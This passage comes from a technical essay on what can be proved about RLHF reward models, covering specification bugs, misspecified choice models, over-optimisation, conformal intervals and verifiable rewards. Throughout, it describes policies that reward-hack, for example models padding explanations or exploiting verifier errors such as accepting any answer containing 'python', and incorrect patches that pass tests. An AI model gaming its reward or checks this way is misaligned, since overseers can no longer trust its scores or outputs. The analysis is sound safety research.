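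The paper's certificate for learned reward models has three conditions: the dataset must not be empty, it must never contain both "p over q" and "q over p", and the model must never score a rejected option above the chosen one. The certificate's conclusion is that the model's preferences are complete and transitive. The paper describes its guarantees as provable, but the code declares this conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

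If a model's preferences are comparisons of expected utility, the conclusion is trivially true, because comparisons between numbers are always complete and transitive, even if the scores are random. The conditions also fit real data badly. If 60% of annotators choose A and 40% choose B, the dataset contains both "A over B" and "B over A", so it fails them. But a dataset with only the majority verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" passes, and so does a model that gives all three the same score.

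The axiom has a more serious flaw. In the printed code, the link between a model's scores and its preferences is only a default, which a user can override. Someone could therefore define a model whose preferences fit the data but are incomplete. The axiom would imply that they are complete, and from that contradiction Lean could prove any statement. Making the link mandatory and proving the certificate as a theorem would solve this.

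Another definition in the paper shows why specifications need checking, not just proofs. It's meant to make an AI defer to people: if people prefer p to everything that they prefer q to, the AI should rank p at least as high as q. The code swaps p and q, so if people rank A above B and B above C, it requires the AI to rank B at least as high as A. Lean checks that proofs follow from the definitions, but it can't check that a definition expresses what its author meant.

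The axioms can still reasonably be defended as requirements on an AI. Someone with cyclic preferences can accept a series of trades that each look like an improvement and end up worse off. A proof that an AI's preferences are transitive would rule that out but would not show that people share those preferences.

### When the model of human choice is wrong

Bradley-Terry is a theory of human choice in which the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the theory is wrong, the scores may not measure what developers want them to, even if they predict choices well. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of a model that infers what customers value from the drinks they buy. If the data omit the temperature, the model may wrongly attribute cold-drink purchases to something else that varies with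 the weather.

Suppose two responses are equally useful, but annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time because it looks more thorough. A reward model that scores the longer response 0.41 points higher predicts that rate correctly, but its scores are wrong as a measure of usefulness.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from several standard models before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

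Steinhardt suggests judging such models by their predictions in many different situations, including ones an experimenter has deliberately changed. For a reward model, a developer could pad some responses without adding information and measure how much more often annotators choose them. This would show the effect of length, but somebody would still have to decide that length shouldn't count.

### Predicting people, aggregating them or following a standard

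The easiest specification to check is that a reward model should predict people's choices. This can be tested by comparing its predicted probabilities with new choices, even if annotators disagree or are inconsistent. But correctly predicting that people will prefer a response 60% of the time doesn't settle what the chatbot should say.

Others want an explicit and fair rule for combining preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that RLHF with Bradley-Terry can reject a response that a majority prefers to every alternative. Its rule, the maximal lottery, would always choose A in the 60/40 example and choose A, B and C equally often in the three-group cycle. Liu and colleagues show that training a language model to win pairwise comparisons against a rival can produce similar mixtures. But majority rule would still leave out the Pell Grant, because it ignores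 how much each person gains or loses.

A third group would have annotators apply a written standard instead of their own taste, which can make judgments more consistent. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people who checked responses against a rubric agreed 89% of the time. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports that better instructions raised the rate of non-conflicting comparisons among annotators from 63% to 75%. A written standard can also make it possible to refute a verdict with a single case, as a car's distance rule does.

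Standards still need interpretation. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) asked experts to rate emotional support from chatbots. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a response soothed the user but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user's position. Ghafouri and colleagues add that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. Even perfect agreement would show only that people understood the standard in the same way, not that the standard was good.

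Prediction seems the best starting point for a formal specification because it leaves the other options available. In the 60/40 example, a developer who has the correct shares can apply majority rule, the Borda count or a maximal lottery. The three fitted scores alone don't show that most people preferred A. To find out whether the grant information was actually better, the developer would need different evidence, such as how many low-income students received the grant after seeing it.

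## Whether guarantees on a reward model survive optimisation against it

A developer can check a reward model's predictions against new choices from annotators, but the result applies only to responses like the ones those annotators compared. Training a chatbot on the reward model's scores then changes the chatbot's responses in whatever way raises the score. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, the chatbot tends to learn to produce it.

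People react to a car's driving, which can make its forecasts of their behaviour wrong, but hardly any pedestrian looks for the movement that the forecaster predicts worst. Training against a reward model comes close to such a search. It makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking when this training keeps raising the score while the quality it should measure stalls or falls.

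### One bad response in 10,000

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 equally likely responses to a prompt. Of these, 9,999 are acceptable, with a true value of 0, and the reward model correctly scores them 0. The other one is harmful, with a true value of −5, but the reward model scores it +5. The reward model is right about 99.99% of responses, and its average error is only 0.001 points.

In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Here the system returns the harmful response whenever it is among the N. (The best-of-20 benchmark for forecasters picks the sample closest to what the person did, rather than the highest-scoring one.)

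| Responses drawn (N) | Chance of returning the harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 64 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% |

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty, so that training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's response probabilities have moved from the original ones. The optimal chatbot gives each response with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). It gives the harmful response 1.5% of the time with β = 1, 69% with β = 0.5, and practically 100% with β = 0.25.

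*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. Regret is the gap in true value between the best possible policy and the one that training produces. But the paper also proves that for any fixed average error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can still lead to high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

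A bound on regret explains how both results can be true. Let ε be the average error and p the probability of the rarest response in the data. If training picks the highest-scoring response, regret is at most the amount by which the model overrates that response plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. Both responses have a probability of at least p, so the two errors add up to at most ε/p. In the example, the bound is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 points, and the actual regret is 5.

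To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 in this way, the average error would have to be at most 0.00001 points. Real chatbots have far more than 10,000 possible responses. If 100 words in an answer could each be either of two equally likely words, the answer would have about 10³⁰ versions, and no dataset could show that the average error was small enough.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the broader result that nobody can construct a non-trivial proxy that is guaranteed to be unhackable, whatever the environment or true reward. These theorems concern guarantees, not how often training goes wrong in practice. A particular training run may never reach the responses that the reward model overrates.

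### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers can't look up the true value of a chatbot's response, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a proxy reward model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained the chatbot to score well on the proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall.

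*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used the same set-up with newer models and measured how often the gold model preferred a chatbot's response to a human-written one. For a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary training raised this win rate from 27% to 67% on summaries but lowered it from 38% to 27% on general instructions. Over-optimisation can therefore leave a chatbot worse than it was before training.

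*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A language model cites some of a request's ten features to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out which features mattered. The true reward is high when an explanation cites those features and few others.

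One proxy rewarded any explanation whose cited features were enough to determine the decision, without penalising irrelevant ones. After 150 steps of training on this proxy, the proxy score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Training on the true reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each proxy preferred the worse of two explanations. This proxy did so in 21% of comparisons, and a proxy that randomly misread 30% of the citations did so in 31%. In the training runs, however, random misreading weakened the learning signal without leading to padding, because a language model can learn to add irrelevant features but not to cause random errors. The check before training predicted the type of failure, though the amount of damage varied between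 replications.

Best-of-N sampling allows a more exact analysis. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that its result depends on scores only through their ranks. If m(u) is the average true value of responses at score percentile u, written as a fraction, the average true value of the chosen response is

∫ N u^(N−1) m(u) du, for u from 0 to 1.

In best-of-N sampling with N = 64, the selected response has a 96% chance of coming from the top 5% of scores. A reward model could therefore be accurate for the other 95% of responses and still lead to poor selections. A useful specification would require true value to keep rising with the score within the top few per cent.

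Whether a reward model's guarantees survive optimisation against it depends on how common very large errors are. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses responses whose true values follow a normal distribution. The best of N such responses exceeds the mean by at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations on average, which is 2.9 for N = 64 and 4.3 for N = 10,000. If errors much larger than this are common enough, the response with the highest score is usually one that the reward model overrates.

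In Gui and colleagues' model, best-of-N keeps improving when errors are normally distributed, but heavy-tailed errors eventually make it no better than picking at random. Even normal errors can make best-of-N worse than random if they are largest for bad responses. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly describes further optimisation becoming useless and then harmful as the tails get heavier.

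The experiments were more encouraging. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models in several domains where a program could check the answers. Failures in the top tail were rare, and all were in code generation. The result may not apply to advice or emotional support, where a program can't check the answers.

### Ignoring changes in wording

One plausible specification is that rewording two responses without changing their meaning must not change which one scores higher. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* with 28 transformations of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. They compared rankings instead of raw scores because a change such as adding quotation marks can make both responses slightly worse.

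One transformation exposed a flaw in the benchmark's mathematics questions, where the preferred response always put the final answer in a typeset box and the rejected one always put it under a heading. Swapping these formats without changing the mathematics could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven reward models that output scores directly, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations.

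Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an extra penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table gives its accuracy before and after the transformations.

| Type of comparison | Standard training | Training with the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
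| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original questions and raised it on the transformed ones, except for safety, where both fell. The penalty also helped somewhat under optimisation. When the reward model was used to choose the best of 64 responses, or to choose responses that way for training a chatbot, a language-model judge preferred the new reward model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

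These are tests, so they cannot rule out failures under transformations that nobody tried. Even a proof of complete invariance would not solve the main problem, because a reward model that overrates a flattering but false answer would then overrate every paraphrase of it too.

Wording accounts for much of what training exploits. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment with a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. Rephrasing the trained language model's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward. The remaining 57% could be a real improvement or an error unrelated to wording.

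### Certifying the direction of a training step

Ono and colleagues certify a more limited property. Their training method draws several responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give responses with a positive advantage and less likely to give those with a negative one, so an error in the sign changes the chatbot's behaviour in the wrong direction.

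The certificate covers changes to the reward model, not to the text. Many reward models first turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, h, and then compute the score as w·h plus a constant, where w is a list of learned weights. If h̄ is the group's average h, the advantage of response j is w·(hⱼ − h̄). Changing w by a total amount τ changes this by at most τ × ‖hⱼ − h̄‖. The sign therefore stays the same for any change smaller than the certified radius

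Δⱼ = |advantage of j| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖.

For example, if the advantage is 0.6 and hⱼ is 3 units from the group's average, the radius is 0.2. The idea comes from randomised smoothing, but this formula needs no random noise.

During training, the method multiplies each response's advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where Δⱼ is the response's radius and ε is a threshold set from the radii in the current batch. With ε = 0.1, a radius of 0.2 halves the response's influence. A radius of 0.05 gives a multiplier of −1, which reverses the update that the reward model's score would otherwise produce.

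The table gives the win rates against human-written responses, according to the gold model.

| Task and chatbot | Before training | Ordinary training | With the sign certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
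| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The method helped most where ordinary training did badly. However, the researchers used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, which a developer who lacks the true reward can't do. When the KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.001), the gold score collapsed with or without the certificate.

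The radius measures how stable a sign is, not whether it is correct. In the example with 10,000 responses, the harmful response has a large positive advantage, so it gets a large radius unless its h is also far from the average, and training then relies on the error. In the experiments, however, responses with larger radii agreed with the gold model more often. The proxy's accuracy stayed at about 60% as the chatbot changed, whereas under ordinary training it fell towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

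### Intervals around a score

Conformal prediction can put an interval around each score and guarantee that the interval contains the human rating with, say, 90% probability. Sheng, Liu and colleagues did this in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) for language models that rate text from 1 to 5, using half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge of 1,600 summaries, the method reported as best balanced produced intervals that covered 90.9% of ratings for factual consistency and were 0.69 points wide on average. For coherence, the intervals covered 89.6% of ratings but were 2.62 points wide. An interval that wide, such as 1.9 to 4.5, hardly separates a bad summary from a good one. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) found similarly wide intervals, 3.05 points at 90.0% coverage, for a judge of responses about images.

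On four reasoning datasets, the same method covered only 84% to 86% of ratings with GPT-4o mini, and another covered as few as 69%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the datasets, with about 200 cases each, were too small for good calibration. Dataset size is probably not the whole explanation. Random splits make calibration and test cases exchangeable, so a valid conformal method should average at least 90% coverage over many splits, even with about 100 calibration cases. The implementations may have broken another of the proof's conditions, for example by using the same data for fitting and calibration.

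*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the intervals to guide training. In its example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good response scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the group's average is 9, so ordinary training makes the good response less likely. The paper's method gives less weight to responses with wide intervals, which should reduce the padded response's influence.

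Pan and colleagues' coverage theorem assumes that responses produced during training are exchangeable with the calibration data, although training changes the responses. They acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals less reliable, and their main experiments use fixed datasets. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) combines several judges but also relies on exchangeability.

Even if the chatbot never changed, picking its highest-scoring responses would break exchangeability. Suppose a reward model's scores are within half a point of the human rating for 95% of responses and 2 points too high for the other 5%. An interval of half a point either way then has 95% coverage. Suppose also that the human ratings of the candidates for a prompt differ by less than a point, so any overrated response outscores all the accurately scored ones. The highest-scoring of 32 candidates is then overrated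 with probability 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, so coverage for the selected responses is 19%.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a real case from drug discovery in which conformal prediction sets with a nominal error rate of 1% were wrong for more than 30% of the compounds they marked as active. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also warns that the guarantee can fail for selected cases. Jin and Ren calibrate only on cases that the same procedure would have selected, which restores the guarantee provided that the order of the calibration cases doesn't affect the selection.

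*Certified by Abstention* (2026) tested this kind of correction on language models' solutions to school mathematics problems. A verifier accepted solutions above a score threshold, which the researchers had calibrated to limit the error rate among accepted solutions. When they applied the threshold to the best of n solutions, the error rate rose with n. Recalibrating on solutions selected in the same way restored the guarantee for every n up to 32. But at n = 32, the guarantee was of almost no practical use in three of the four main settings, because the verifier accepted at most 0.5% of solutions.

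*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) includes selection in its calibration. For each calibration prompt, the method records how highly the judge ranked the response that people liked best. It can then produce a shortlist that contains people's favourite with a stated probability. Guaranteeing a single final choice requires a further assumption, and the system may abstain. The shortlist guarantee depends on new prompts and candidates being like those in the calibration data, so retraining the chatbot could invalidate it.

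*C-GRPO* (2026) handles retraining by recalibrating at each checkpoint, a saved stage of training, and its guarantee holds separately at each one. The method compares the model's outputs with reference answers, which developers can reuse. A reward model for human preferences would need new ratings at each checkpoint, because the chatbot's responses would be new. Collecting 1,000 ratings at each of 100 checkpoints would mean 100,000 ratings.

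### Rewards that a program can check

Developers can avoid learned reward models for some tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares a final answer with an answer key or runs code against tests. If only correct responses pass the check, searching harder for responses that pass does no harm.

Rule-based checkers work fairly well for mathematics with short answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that when these checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time. They also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of an unexpected format. These wrong rejections slow learning, but they don't give the model a false answer to exploit.

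The researchers then added a language model to recheck the rejected answers, which raised average accuracy after training from 55.0% to 57.3%. Fine-tuning this verifier raised the share of wrongly rejected answers it recovered on a fixed test set from 49% to 62%. But training led the model to exploit the fine-tuned verifier's errors, and accuracy peaked at 55.6%, lower than with the original verifier. Text as simple as empty characters could make such verifiers accept a wrong answer.

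Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies finds that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors multiply the learning signal by

1 − (rate of wrong acceptances) − (rate of wrong rejections),

so rates of 10% and 20% leave 70% of it. In one experiment, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions reduced a model's final accuracy only from 76% to 72%, although another model collapsed at 30%. In a different experiment, a checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 86% to under 1%.

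Checks on code are easier to exploit than checks on short mathematical answers. The survey reports that for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, an automated attacker found an incorrect patch that passed the tests. Formal proofs leave much less room for error, but a correct proof can still prove the wrong statement. An audit of five benchmarks found many formal statements that were trivial or impossible to prove.

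A check can also get worse as models improve. In one case the survey describes, a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Developers therefore have to retest a check on each new model's outputs.

### Tasks that only people can judge

No program can check whether a letter of condolence is kind or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. Some physical tasks pose the same problem. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robots' behaviour. People can judge any task, and their verdicts come closest to what the task is meant to achieve, but those verdicts are expensive and sometimes inconsistent. Methods that give cheaper, earlier or more frequent verdicts generally reveal less about whether the robot did well.

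For these tasks, a developer can specify the behaviour of the finished chatbot instead of the reward model, much as engineers specify a car's distance from pedestrians instead of its forecasts. Suppose the developer stops training, draws 1,000 new prompts at random and asks people to compare the new chatbot's responses with the old one's. If they prefer the new chatbot's response for 600 of the prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 57% to 63%. This result doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy, because people judge the chatbot's responses directly.

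The developer can't use the same 1,000 prompts both to choose the best of 50 versions and to certify the winner, since the winner's score would partly reflect luck. A separate set of prompts solves that problem, but it doesn't help if training has exploited a weakness in people's judgement. For example, if annotators favour longer answers, a chatbot that has learned to pad its answers will pass the test.
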